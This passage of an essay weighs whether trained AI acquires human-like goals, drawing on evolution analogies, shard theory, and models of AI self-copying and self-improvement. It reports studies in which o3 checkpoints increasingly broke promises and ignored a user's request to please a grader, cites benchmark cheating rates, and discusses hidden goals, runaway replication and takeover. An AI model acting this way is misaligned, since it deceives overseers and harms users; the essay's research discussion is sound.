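Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect AI trained on human writing to be much less like people than this view predicts. They argue, partly by comparison with human evolution, that training keeps whatever internal mechanisms happen to score well, which produces a complicated mix of alien drives that only resemble what the developers wanted. Friendly conversation from an AI would be weak evidence against their view, because playing a character does not require sharing its feelings, just as a sober actor can play a drunk.

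Højmark and colleagues mention a simple case that shows what such a drive might be. An AI played a video game in which it had to run through a level and collect a coin, and it learned to run to the right, which no person would describe as an ambition. During training this looked exactly like wanting the coin, and the difference appeared only in levels where the coin was somewhere else.

In a 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued, among other points, that a model trained on human text already has human concepts, such as honesty and harm, before its developers start to shape its behaviour, and that training can use them. The game-playing AI had read nothing about coins or why anyone would want them, so it could learn to run to the right as easily as it could learn to get the coin. A language model has read many descriptions of honest people, so "be honest"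 may be easier for it to learn than a strange rule that produces the same answers.

Marks and colleagues make a similar argument about reuse. The human arm, the bat's wing and the whale's flipper all evolved from the forelimb of a common ancestor, because altering an existing structure was easier than starting again. Likewise, altering a character that the network can already simulate should be easier during training than building a new source of goals.

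Training on human writing makes human-like goals more likely but does not guarantee them. Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a mind could understand honesty perfectly and not care about it. Training also settles on a human concept only if that concept earns good scores. If scorers reward answers that merely sound honest, training may settle on sounding honest, which is also a human concept and one that confidence tricksters rely on.

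Carlsmith also argues that alien motives need not be dangerous. A model might refuse to deceive people for a reason no human would recognise, and the refusal would protect them just as well. In his view, safety depends on how the model behaves when it could do serious harm. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence has options its training never covered, and that most alien motives would then give it some reason to use our resources. Even if Carlsmith is right, his argument does not support predicting AI from human behaviour, because it implies that an AI could be safe without being like us.

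### Training for the score

Reinforcement learning gives a model a reason to attend to the automatic grader that scores its work, something absent from most human stories. A model whose goal is a high score will behave the same as one whose goal is to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards what they intended. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed models' beliefs about the grader to tell these two goals apart.

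Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. If both copies used the marks that users preferred, the model's goal was to please users. If both used the marks that the grader preferred, the model was what the researchers call a reward-seeker. As a check, they tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and on short programming tasks it identified the correct party each time.

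They then applied it to versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve ability and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more, though this trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. Their preferences between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

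The clearest result came from a test of honesty in which a model could finish its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. An early version of o3 broke the promise 40% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 24% of the time after reading that it rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In another example, which the researchers picked for its clarity, a user asked for an odd number, a note in the file revealed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model disregarded the user's request in order to please the grader.

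Reward-seeking is not obviously inhuman, since some pupils want to know only what will be in the exam. But a reward-seeker's other apparent traits are a weaker guide to how it will act. Someone who knew that the late version of o3 kept its promises 91% of the time in one condition might have called it honest, and would have been badly wrong about its behaviour in the other condition. These versions had no safety training, so the result does not show how far the o3 that OpenAI released was a reward-seeker.

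Researchers have begun to study why reinforcement learning strengthens some tendencies and not others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. *Physics of RL*, an essay built on a toy mathematical model, presents the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking can start very rare and still become dominant if the training is varied enough.

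Simple arithmetic shows why variety in training tasks could matter. Suppose a model has a special trick for each kind of task, and also a general habit of working out what the grader wants, which works equally well on all of them. At first, the model is 1,000 times less likely to use the general habit than the trick. Each round of training doubles the weight of any approach that would have worked. After 20 rounds on a single kind of task, both weights have grown by the same factor, so the trick is still 1,000 times more likely. But if the 20 rounds are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, each trick doubles only twice while the general habit doubles 20 times, making it about 260 times more likely than any trick. Real training is much messier, and it cannot strengthen a habit that never occurs.

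### Traits that come along for the ride

Reinforcement learning can also spread traits that nobody rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks them with the Price equation, which George Price introduced to describe changes in gene frequency under natural selection. In its simplest form, with perfect inheritance, the equation is

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*.

Here *z* is a trait, *w* is the success of whatever has it, and a bar marks an average. The covariance, Cov, is positive when the trait tends to go with success. Suppose half of a model's answers have a confident tone. These score 0.8 on average and the others score 0.6, perhaps because the confident answers are correct more often. The covariance is then 0.05 and the average score is 0.7. If training kept answers in proportion to their scores, the confident share would rise by 0.05/0.7, or about 0.07, from 50% to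 57%, even though the grader never looked at tone.

The equation applies to both human and non-human traits. A hitchhiking trait might be politeness learned from the training text or a quirk with no human equivalent. Reinforcement learning can therefore preserve some parts of a human character by accident and gradually remove others.

Developers can also deliberately strengthen human virtues in a model. As The Decoder reported in *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer*, researchers added a few conversations that tested qualities such as truthfulness and fairness to a model's usual reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including some in fields the conversations had not covered. This is the reverse of the insecure-code result, and it fits the idea that training on a few good deeds makes the Assistant a better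 person overall.

Recent models do cheat less, at least in tests. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited flaws in the scoring at a rate of 0.8% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, while several competitors were above 10%. These figures are encouraging, but a skilled reward-seeker that recognised the test would also score well. Højmark and colleagues saw this happen in one transcript, where a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward it.

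### Whether the likeness would last

Marks and colleagues give some reasons to think that a human character could survive much more training. Developers substantially increased post-training during 2025, and the researchers did not find that the persona selection model became a worse guide that year. Also, if today's assistants are recognisable characters, future pre-training text will contain many descriptions of them, which gives the next model a ready-made character to continue.

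Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates how the outcome of reinforcement learning can also depend on the model's state beforehand, partly through a rich-get-richer effect. A model that already tends to be honest will try honest solutions more often, so training has more of them to reward.

But reinforcement learning can produce highly capable systems without any human character, such as AlphaZero. Marks and colleagues accept that training on a far larger scale could create goals outside any persona, especially if developers train AI for work that people have never done. Their examples are running hundreds of scattered factories directly and interpreting raw genetic data. A model would find little in human writing to imitate when doing such work.

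In Liron Shapira's interview *AI Genius Returns To Warn Of "Ruthless Sociopathic AI"*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes says he expects a superintelligence to be ruthless. He thinks the friendliness of today's models will not carry over. If he is right, evidence from language models would be of limited use, because it would concern the wrong kind of AI. The findings on o3 give his worry some support, since they show that one human-like trait, keeping promises, came to depend on the score. They do not show that the model's whole character disappeared, and nobody has observed training on the scale that a superintelligence might need.

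Even if AIs remained humanlike, that would reveal less about how they would behave than it seems to, because people differ so much. Human writing includes both Florence Nightingale and Caligula, and a model can simulate either. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous AI behaviour to come from recognisable human traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. Yudkowsky and Soares dismissed the idea that an AI might resent its work as a human worker would, but Marks and colleagues take it seriously, because a network might give the Assistant the grudge that a person in its position would feel. Whether the AI was safe would then depend heavily on which kind of person training had selected.

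Some of the choices a superintelligence would face have no human precedent. People cannot make exact copies of themselves or merge with them, and most would resist permanent deletion even if a duplicate survived. Marks and colleagues list traits that seldom appear in fiction, including being comfortable with being switched off and cooperating with many copies of oneself, and they recommend adding characters with these traits to the training text. Without such characters, a model deciding whether to run ten thousand copies of itself would have to draw on the most similar human story, which might be about a parent, an employer or an invading army.

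## What human evolution shows about the goals that training produces

Parents are the most obvious human comparison for an agent that can copy itself, but most parents have far fewer children than they could. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that women worldwide have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of countries are below 2.1, roughly the rate that keeps a population stable without migration. South Korea's rate that year was 0.75. If it stayed there, every 100 people in one generation would have about 36 children and 13 grandchildren.

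Natural selection has always favoured individuals who left more descendants. People now understand reproduction better than any earlier generation did, but they mostly use that knowledge to have fewer children. A man could also spread his genes easily by donating sperm, but the blogger TekhneMakre points out in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a 2023 debate with the writer Jacob Cannell, that few men are interested.

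### A warning and a reassurance

Yudkowsky and Soares take this history as a warning that training an AI for a goal need not give it that goal, because a process can select very hard for one thing and produce a mind that wants something else. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares (2022) uses thought experiments to check what people want. In one, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that would serve your fitness better by calculation. An agent that cared only about inclusive fitness would accept at once, but Soares would refuse. In another, children move to silicon bodies and leave their DNA behind. Few parents would feel that they had lost nearly everything they valued, which suggests that they do not love their children for their genes.

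The same history is mildly reassuring about runaway replication, because it shows that natural selection can produce agents that don't try to maximise their offspring. In the late 1980s, the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rejected the idea that animals and people pursue fitness as such. Evolution gave them separate mechanisms for finding food, attracting mates and protecting their young, which usually led to descendants in the conditions their ancestors lived in. If selection acted on AI systems as Hendrycks expects, it might likewise produce drives that usually led to copying, without any plan to make as many copies as possible. The reassurance is limited because one of those drives could be a desire to copy itself, and an AI system could do that in a second, while our ancestors could not.

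Selection acts on what an agent does, so it can favour a goal unrelated to what it rewards. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* gives the example of an AI that wants paperclips in the distant future. The AI has a reason to do well in training, because good performance leads to deployment, where it could gain influence. Training would therefore strengthen its desire for paperclips, even though nobody rewarded that desire.

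Another AI might want a high number in the file that records its rewards. If it edited the file without changing the reward used in training, training would not strengthen that goal. But if passing the tests was the easiest way to raise the number, training would strengthen it. So whether a goal survives can depend on which options the agent has at the time. Sexual desire, for example, spread genes reliably enough while people had few ways to have sex without risking pregnancy.

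Soares hopes it is uncontroversial that people don't maximise fitness. He also makes a much stronger claim, that if an AI's goals included what is good only in the way that ours include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. He expects small differences between goals to grow as an agent gains more options. For foragers, raising children and spreading genes were nearly the same activity, and only people with advanced technology could do one without the other.

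### Pale moths and small families

The AI safety writer Kaj Sotala argues that fitness measures selection and is not its target. He imagines breeding moths for pale wings. At the start, 60% of the gene copies are a pale variant and 40% a dark one, and he breeds only the moths that look pale enough to him. Each pale copy leaves 45 copies in the next generation and each dark copy leaves 32.5, so the pale share rises to 67.5%. The numbers 45 and 32.5 are the variants' fitness. But Sotala is trying to get pale moths, and it would be strange to say that he is trying to get fit ones.

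The trait that natural selection favours can change. England's peppered moths were mostly pale until factory soot made dark wings better camouflage, and they became mostly pale again after the air improved. Sotala concludes that evolution, unlike a developer training an AI to classify pictures, did not train our ancestors towards one constant goal.

The AI researcher Leo Gao replied that the two kinds of moth differ because a breeder chooses a colour first, and the moths' fitness depends on that choice. In the wild, the soot came first, and dark wings spread because they helped moths survive and reproduce. Gao therefore thinks it reasonable to say that natural selection favours survival and reproduction, while the colours that serve them change. This seems right as a description of selection, but it does not settle what an evolved mind should want, because selection could only reward the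 particular things that moths or people did.

Sotala thinks people still want most of what evolution selected them to want. Sexual desire alone was never enough to produce descendants, because children need years of care to survive. Many people also want children for their own sake. In a 2022 study he cites, 78% of people either had children or wanted them.

People also limited their families long before modern contraception. Foragers, who had to carry small children from camp to camp, often abandoned or killed infants they could not support. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, researchers recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. Farmers, whose children could work from a young age, had larger families. Sotala suggests that people evolved to weigh having children against other things depending on their circumstances, and still do. If so, an AI trained for one goal throughout might keep to it more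 reliably than people keep to having children.

This history weakens contraception as an example of a sudden break with evolution. But Gao pointed out that an old motive can produce new behaviour. People have always feared death and cared about others, yet for most of history nobody could do much about smallpox. Then, within a few generations, they learned to manufacture vaccines, set up international bodies and eradicated the disease. An observer might have thought that humans had suddenly acquired a drive to eliminate diseases. An AI's behaviour could likewise change drastically without any change in its motives.

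In his answer to Gao, Sotala accepted that a behaviour can stop serving its original purpose when conditions change. He rejected the stronger claim that we should expect an AI's behaviour to become almost unrecognisable. Human history supports him on both points, since people with contraceptives have fewer children than their grandparents did but still love the ones they have. This evidence is less reassuring if a superintelligence's options would change much more than people's have.

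### Success by the numbers

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, thinks evolution succeeded in aligning humans with its goal of reproductive success. Soares uses the term "sharp left turn" for a sudden increase in an AI's abilities that its good behaviour fails to keep up with. If humans had gone through such a turn, Cannell argues, our intelligence should have made us fail by evolution's measure. He estimates that we have instead done more than 10,000 times as well by that measure as a typical species of great ape. He adds that nobody has found ruins left by an earlier species whose intelligence stopped it from reproducing.

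TekhneMakre answers that selection within a species does not track the species' total numbers. A gene will spread to the whole species if its carriers have more offspring than their neighbours, even if each copy in the population slightly lowers everyone's number of offspring and the species shrinks or dies out as a result. Genes succeed by becoming more common than their rivals, and most people do little to make their own genes more common.

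In their debate, TekhneMakre also argues that population growth is a poor guide to what people want. People developed technology for many reasons, and the power it gave them temporarily increased the number of copies of their DNA. We can learn what people want for its own sake from what they do when they no longer need to get something else first, so low birth rates in rich countries are better evidence than the size of the world's population. Those rates may not last, since groups that have many children will become a larger share of humanity if their children do the same. But that would be a result of selection, not a sign that people had been pursuing fitness all along.

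Cannell replies that we should judge the population rather than its individual members. In many species only a small fraction of individuals reproduce, so a population can do well even when most of its members do badly. He expects something similar of AI if many different systems exist, because their faults would partly cancel out. But he accepts that the comparison would fail if a single early AI took over the world. He likens this to one medieval person gaining control of the world by magic, and puts the chance that the result would still score reasonably well on fitness at between 50% and 90%, which leaves at least a 10% chance of disaster.

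How well evolution did also depends on which organisms one counts. The blogger tailcalled points out in *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* that evolution produced bacteria and trees as well as people. Bacteria are closer to runaway replication than we are, since they multiply whenever they can, but we can learn nothing from them about what an agent that can reflect on its goals would do.

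By the end of the debate, TekhneMakre no longer thought it made sense to call people "misaligned with evolution", because evolution does not plan and has no goal that people could share. Soares had already agreed that evolution cannot want anything, but neither thinks this saves the optimistic view. The warning depends only on the fact that a process selected strongly for one thing and produced minds that pursue another. An AI might one day decide, similarly, that humans were too confused for their wishes to count.

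### A billion lessons to one

The AI researcher Quintin Pope objects that AI training does not work like evolution. Genes specify roughly how a brain starts out and which experiences it finds rewarding, and the brain then learns from experience. Evolution cannot correct a person who is learning the wrong thing. It can only change which genes are common in the next generation. In AI training, by contrast, each adjustment changes the model whose behaviour was scored, and developers can pause training to change the examples or the scoring.

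Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates how much faster people learn within a lifetime than they evolve. Even if a brain changes only twice a second, it changes about 1.2 billion times in 20 years, while evolution takes a single step. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, but people pass some of it on through culture. If only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned survived, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. Pope thinks that people's disregard for fitness is an easily predicted result of this arrangement, and that no sensible developer would copy the arrangement.

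He also rejects the usual story about contraception, in which evolution trained people on the savanna and then released them into cities. People who use contraceptives today learned from modern surroundings, not from the savanna, so they and their ancestors are more like two models trained on different data than one model moved to a new setting. A difference between two such models does not show that either would change its goals if it were moved.

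The writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that this is reassuring. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), he argues that if a person's values depend so heavily on what they experience, then an AI's goals will depend on the details of its training, which developers change with every new model. Pope answered that a system's values could hardly come from anywhere else. Pope is right, but his answer is reassuring only if developers know which training produces which values.

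Mowshowitz also argues that if people had turned out to work consciously and mainly for their genetic fitness, almost everyone would find that encouraging about AI, so the fact that they did not must be at least slightly discouraging. Pope replied that he found such a world close to impossible, because evolution's structure would have made human goals diverge from genetic fitness whether or not AI training is prone to a similar divergence.

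A simple calculation shows how far apart they are. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that strong selection generally gives minds some goal other than the one it selects for. If that general rule holds, people were bound not to maximise fitness. If it does not, the peculiarities of evolution could still have led to the same result, with probability *q*. After looking at people, we should give the general rule a probability of

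1 / (1 + *q*).

If *q* is 0.5, the probability rises from 50% to 67%. If *q* is 0.9, it rises only to 53%, and if *q* is 1, it does not rise. Mowshowitz's argument shows that people are some evidence unless *q* is exactly 1, but Pope's shows that this evidence may be very weak, because the gap between one step of evolution and a billion steps of learning would make *q* large.

That conclusion depends on knowing why humans diverged, and the AI researcher Jan Kulveit doubts that we know this. He calls Pope's account of our past something between speculative and wrong, because animals had ways to pass on what they learned long before human culture. Many young animals imitate their parents, and beavers leave their dams to the next generation. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about 10% of neurons respond similarly when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another monkey perform it.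 One reader objected that all these channels are far weaker than speech. But if monkeys could already learn a lot by watching, an inability to pass on learning may not have been what held them back.

Kulveit suspects that the decisive event was the start of cultural evolution, in which ideas and practices spread from brain to brain and compete. Something small might have set it off, and we do not know whether something similar could happen among AI systems. He observes that evolution kept brains mostly in line with fitness in every species except ours. Mowshowitz gives the example of monastic orders, whose ideas can spread while their members have no children. He argues that such cultures stayed small in the past, but that faster cultural change has weakened the influence of reproduction on what people value. If Kulveit is right, developers should worry about how each model is trained and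 also about ideas that spread among AI systems faster than anyone can retrain those systems.

But Kulveit shares Pope's scepticism about predicting sudden leaps in AI from human history. He argues that we understand that history too poorly to use it as proof of danger or of safety.

### A friend's smile

Pope prefers to compare AI training with how a person learns. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, an AI safety podcast, he said that the brain learns mostly by predicting what it will sense next, and a little from reward. He sees the same mixture in the pre-training and reinforcement learning of language models. Pope and Alex Turner, lead author on the power-seeking theorems, set out a theory of how people acquire values from this kind of learning.

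CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) illustrates the theory with a friend's smile. You decide to spend time with a friend and tell her a joke. She smiles, and your brain's reward system responds. Learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile and makes similar thoughts more likely in similar situations. After enough such events, you have a lasting tendency to favour plans that involve your friend. Turner and Pope call such a tendency a shard, and they think human values consist of many shards, each active only in some situations. For example, friendship might shape your plans for Saturday evening without affecting how you fill in a form at work.

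Genes could not contain a description of your friend or your sister. In this theory, they supply only crude rewards and a rough starting structure, and people's values develop from these through experience. People also come to value things other than the reward itself. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them endless bliss if it killed someone they loved. The comparison with a human lifetime therefore supports the claim by Yudkowsky and Soares that a trained mind need not want whatever its training rewards. But it suggests that the mind will come to value things that were present when the rewards came.

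Turner and Pope propose studying how people acquire their values, so that developers can produce good values in AI by a similar process. Pope compares the task to copying a painting without knowing which qualities matter. A photograph would reproduce the colours more exactly than a second painter could, but the painter's copy would also have brushstrokes and the smell of paint. Similarly, an AI that acquired its values as people do might pick up important parts of human values that nobody had thought to specify.

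Critics of the proposal doubt that what makes people kind would also make a superintelligence kind. Most people live among others of roughly equal power, and someone who had always been able to destroy any opponent might not have learned to care about other people. Supporters answer that parents have almost complete power over their babies and usually love them, and that some people care deeply about animals. Parents are a questionable example because evolution selected for parental love unusually directly. Concern for animals is a better example, though it varies widely from person to person.

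Supporters see this variation as an opportunity. Picking the most caring person out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of selection, since ten yes-or-no choices can single out one of 1,024 people. If so little selection makes a large difference, they argue, someone who understood the causes might be able to make a much larger one. But finding a very kind person is easier than explaining how she became kind, and Turner and Pope have not yet specified in their theory which rewards and experiences would produce such a person.

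### Tests that evolution never ran

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith adds that developers can test what they have made. People who use condoms are not deceiving evolution, so a developer designing humans could have given some early ones contraceptives, watched what they did with them and changed the design. Natural selection does not involve testing designs in new environments in advance, so it could not correct anything until people were already living in cities and taking the pill.

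Selective breeding is closer to AI training in this respect, because breeders watch their animals and choose among them. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* makes this comparison but warns that if people bred dogs up to superintelligence, the dogs might build a utopia for themselves and fill it with ideal companions shaped like owners, leaving no place for the original owners. The essay adds that breeders would have plenty of time to notice and correct such tendencies, as would developers who checked a model's goals often while it became more capable.

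Like Darwin's breeders, developers can correct only the faults they can see. One defender of Yudkowsky's position gives the example of the tiger, which is bright orange although it hunts among green leaves. Its prey are bad at telling orange from green, so the coat hides it from them well enough, though a person would see it more easily. A model may likewise have faults that are obvious to everyone except its scorers.

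Carlsmith accepts that this kind of testing would fail if an AI deliberately hid its goals, and that developers would first have to rule out such deception by other means. Nobody can exactly rehearse the first occasion on which an AI could take over, either. He therefore wants developers to avoid changing the AI and its situation at the same time. An employer might get to know someone well before giving them a dangerous job, but this would be of little use if the person took a drug on their first day that made them cleverer and altered their personality. Humans changed at the same time as their situation, since their knowledge and their surroundings were both transformed within a few thousand years.

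### What each comparison predicts

Both comparisons allow for an AI that does its training tasks well. In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, a character called Simplicia objects that developers routinely train systems to do very specific tasks, and it works. This fairly answers the claim that training never produces what it rewards. But hunger also worked well for our ancestors, and the dispute is about what happens when an agent can do things that were impossible during training.

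If training resembles evolution, an AI will acquire drives that merely correlated with high scores, and its goals will be hard to predict from its training examples. The comparison would gain support if, under different training methods, models that behaved well in many varied tests kept dropping the intended goal as soon as they had new means to satisfy some other drive.

If training resembles a human lifetime, an AI's goals should reflect what it was attending to when it earned its rewards. Researchers could test this by giving two copies of a model the same rewards but different experiences, and predicting beforehand what each copy would come to value. If the predictions were correct and stayed correct as the models became more capable, that would support the comparison. The models that learned the same preferences about cheese but generalised from them differently are a small example,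 though neither became much more capable afterwards.

The later versions of o3, which sided more and more with their grader, do not fit either comparison well. They resemble people who learn about genetics and start working to spread their genes. Carlsmith points out that training can use concepts a model already has, which may explain why AI differs from us here. Our distant ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness, so evolution could not make them care about it directly, but a language model has the concept of a grader from its training text. Having a concept is not always enough, though, since our ancestors knew what grandchildren were and evolution still did not make everyone plan to have as many as possible.

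Suppose that training often rewarded an AI for splitting large jobs among copies of itself. If training resembles evolution, the AI might acquire a drive that only accompanied copying during training, and nobody could predict whether it would make endless copies or none once it became more powerful. If training is more like learning within a human lifetime, the AI would probably keep associating copies with large jobs, and would be much less inclined to copy itself onto an idle computer when there was no work to do.

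## Whether a reasoning agent would limit its own copying

Suppose an agent wants copies only for what they can do, as an employer wants staff. Copies supply labour and can continue the work if the original breaks down. But they use computers and electricity that the agent could have used for something else. Copying also risks goal drift, a change in final goals between an agent and its copies or successors, which could leave the agent with workers that ignore it or compete with it.

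### Nineteen copies or ninety-nine

Suppose that *n* copies do work worth 100 ln(1 + *n*) to the agent, where ln is the natural logarithm. The first copy adds about 69, the tenth about 10 and the hundredth about 1, because the agent assigns the most useful jobs first. Each copy costs 1 to run. It also has a 1% chance of drifting, which would cost the agent 400, so the expected loss from drift is 4 per copy. The agent therefore expects to gain

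100 ln(1 + *n*) − 5*n*,

which is highest at *n* = 19. The twentieth copy would add 4.9 and cost 5. Without drift, a copy would cost only 1, and the agent would stop at 99. If it made 99 copies and ignored a real 1% risk, it would expect to lose about 34 overall, so it would have done better to make none.

This agent doesn't have to be modest to stop at 19 copies. It also doesn't care whether anyone else wanted the computers, so stopping there would not make the copies harmless.

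The result changes if every copy is worth the same amount, say 6. With a 1% risk of drift, each copy brings a net gain of 6 − 1 − 4 = 1, however many the agent has already made. The agent therefore copies itself until resources run out. This is runaway replication, even though the agent reasons carefully and has no urge to reproduce. With a 2% risk, each copy brings a net loss of 2 × 4 + 1 − 6 = 3, so the agent makes none. The threshold between unlimited copying and none is a 1.25% risk. In the first example, by contrast, raising the risk from 1% to 2% only reduces the number of copies from 19 to 10.

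Which example is more realistic depends on the agent's goal. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi values each digit as much as the last, so its returns may stay constant for a very long time. An agent translating a novel would soon have more copies than chapters, so further copies would add little. Rising costs could also stop the first agent from copying itself. With a 1% risk of drift, copying is no longer worthwhile once running a copy costs more than 2, which might happen when all the cheap computers are in use.

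Insurance against accidents gives an agent a reason to make a few copies of itself, but seldom many. If each instance has an independent 10% chance of being destroyed by accident, two instances leave a 1% chance of losing them all, and six leave a one-in-a-million chance, so a seventh would add very little protection. Accidents may not be independent, because a single software fault could disable every identical copy, but then making more copies would not help much either.

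The figure of 1% for drift needs explanation, since a copied file normally matches the original exactly. A copy might drift later as it learned from different experiences, or the agent might change it on purpose to make it more capable. The loss could also be much larger than 400 if a drifted copy copied itself. Much of the argument for restraint therefore depends on how an agent would regard a successor that differed slightly from it.

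### A paperclip maker that fears its staff

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2018) models a situation in which some self-improvement is too dangerous for the AI itself. He starts from the "jungle" economy of the economists Piccione and Rubinstein, in which a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has. An AI that wants paperclips begins with no power but can spend resources to become stronger. If every step gains more resources than it uses, the AI continues until it is stronger than every human and owns everything.

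Gans then assumes that the AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power takes a specialist in gaining power. The paperclip AI now has the same problem with this specialist that people have with the paperclip AI. The specialist has a different goal, wants more than its maker has, and would be stronger than its maker. Once running, it would seize the paperclip AI's steel and use it to gain more power. The number of paperclips would fall to zero, so the paperclip AI leaves the specialist switched off.

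The paperclip AI can still switch on a research AI that looks for ways to make paperclips from wood. The research AI can't seize anything, and it would refuse to create a power-gathering AI for the same reason. In the model, the paperclip AI remains powerless and has to trade for its materials.

Gans argues that the agent would need the specialist both to hand over whatever it seized and to switch itself off when the job was done. If the specialist gave any weight to the possibility that someone might need it again, it would stay on, and if it thought it might need more power, it would keep gathering it with resources that could have become paperclips. This is the same difficulty as with Bostrom's agent that never stops counting its paperclips, and the argument has the same weakness, since a specialist that disliked using up resources might stop.

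The more serious objection is that an AI would take everything after all if it could make itself more powerful without creating a separate agent or changing its original goal. Gans says his paper cannot settle whether an AI could do this. His model also has little bearing on exact copies. A copy that wants as many paperclips as possible, whoever makes them, has the same interests as the original, so the original has no conflict to fear.

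### Bending and casting

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) regards Gans's assumptions as debatable and tries to do without them. He first claims that an AI able to improve itself has reason to fear more capable systems, including improved versions of itself. Its reasons are the same ones people have to fear AI, namely the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence, and the difficulty of alignment (giving an AI the goals its maker intends).

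Salib imagines an AI (AI1) whose training rewarded it for making paperclips. It made them by bending metal and came to value bending metal for its own sake. AI1 now trains a more capable successor (AI2) with the same rewards. AI2 discovers that casting paperclips in moulds is faster and comes to value casting. AI2 is better at making paperclips, but it is a disaster for AI1 because it will use metal that AI1 wanted to bend. AI2 might also destroy AI1 to stop it interfering.

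AI1 could not easily avoid this by copying its love of bending into AI2. It can copy the reward rules its programmers wrote, but what it learned to value is spread over billions of numbers that nobody yet knows how to read. Salib cites a real system rewarded for opening chests, each of which needed a key. It learned to collect keys, and when researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

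Second, he claims that AIs capable of improving themselves will probably recognise this danger and hold back. Whether they do depends on the order in which they become able to improve themselves, see the risk and align a successor. The table lists the six possible orders with Salib's ratings of the danger to people. The last column gives his rating for a world in which that order is likely rather than a fluke.

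| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Danger at first sight | Danger if this order is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves, then pauses | Moderate | Moderate or high |
| Improve, align, see risk | Improves without a pause | High | Low |
| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low | Low |
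| Align, see risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High | Low |
| Align, improve, see risk | Improves as soon as it can | High | Low |

Salib considers the third order by far the most likely, because AIs should usually solve easier problems first. To improve itself deliberately, an AI has to understand that it has goals and that a better system might pursue them in unexpected ways. That understanding is nearly enough to recognise the risk, but self-improvement also requires advanced research skills. Alignment seems harder still, because there are probably many ways to build a more capable AI and only a few of them give it the right goals. People fit this pattern, since almost anyone can understand the danger in *Terminator 2*, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment.

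The last column has lower ratings because the orders that look most dangerous would be likely only if alignment were unexpectedly easy, in which case people could probably solve it too. This is reassuring about alignment in general, but it assumes that people would use the solution in time.

Salib predicts that progress will level off when AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way." AI systems have kept improving since he wrote this, but because people decided to improve them, the prediction remains largely untested.

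### Exact copies, small steps and a solved problem

Salib's argument is much stronger for improved successors than for exact copies. An exact copy has not been retrained, so it starts with the same values as the original, even if neither could describe them. Salib considers an AI that makes millions of exact copies of itself and gives two reasons for caution. One is that large groups, such as corporations and governments, often do things that few of their members want. The other is that an AI's goal may refer to itself. If an AI wants to maximise the metal that it personally bends, each copy will want to maximise the metal that the copy bends, and will compete with the original for metal.

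The second reason depends on how the goal refers to the agent. Two people given copies of a note that reads "water Anna's plants" will water the same plants, but if the note reads "water my plants" and each person takes it as their own, they will water different ones. Salib expects goals of the second kind by default, because training rewards a system for what it does itself. This seems plausible for a reward-seeker like the late version of o3, since two copies that each want a high score have little reason to help each other. It is less plausible for a system that has learned to care about what its users ask for, because a cure for a disease is equally good whichever copy finds it.

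An agent could also improve itself in small steps. It might make a successor that was 1% better, keep the old version running and test the new one before trusting it. It could repeat a test thousands of times on identical copies, which no employer can do with a job applicant. But if each step had a 1% chance of changing the agent's goals, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 steps would do so. Checks that caught nine out of ten such changes would reduce this to just under 10%.

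The agent would also have to decide which version should check new ones. If each version approved the next, small changes could accumulate without any version noticing much difference. The original could instead check every successor against the original goal, but after enough improvements it might no longer understand the successors.

The agent could avoid some of these difficulties by running faster. Salib accepts that better hardware would be a relatively limited and low-risk improvement, though the agent might have to build a chip factory, which people could notice. He adds that a mind running very fast might develop new priorities, because the physical world would seem slow to it.

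Finally, an agent might solve alignment, which would leave it with little to fear from its successors. Salib expects AIs of roughly human ability to find the problem about as hard as we do, but thinks superhuman AIs would probably solve it before we did. His argument therefore gives much more reason to expect restraint from AIs on the way to superintelligence than from a superintelligence. In the first copying example, an agent that eliminated drift would go from 19 copies to 99. In the second, it would copy itself until resources ran out, even if the risk had previously been high enough to stop it from making any copies.

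### Probes that build probes

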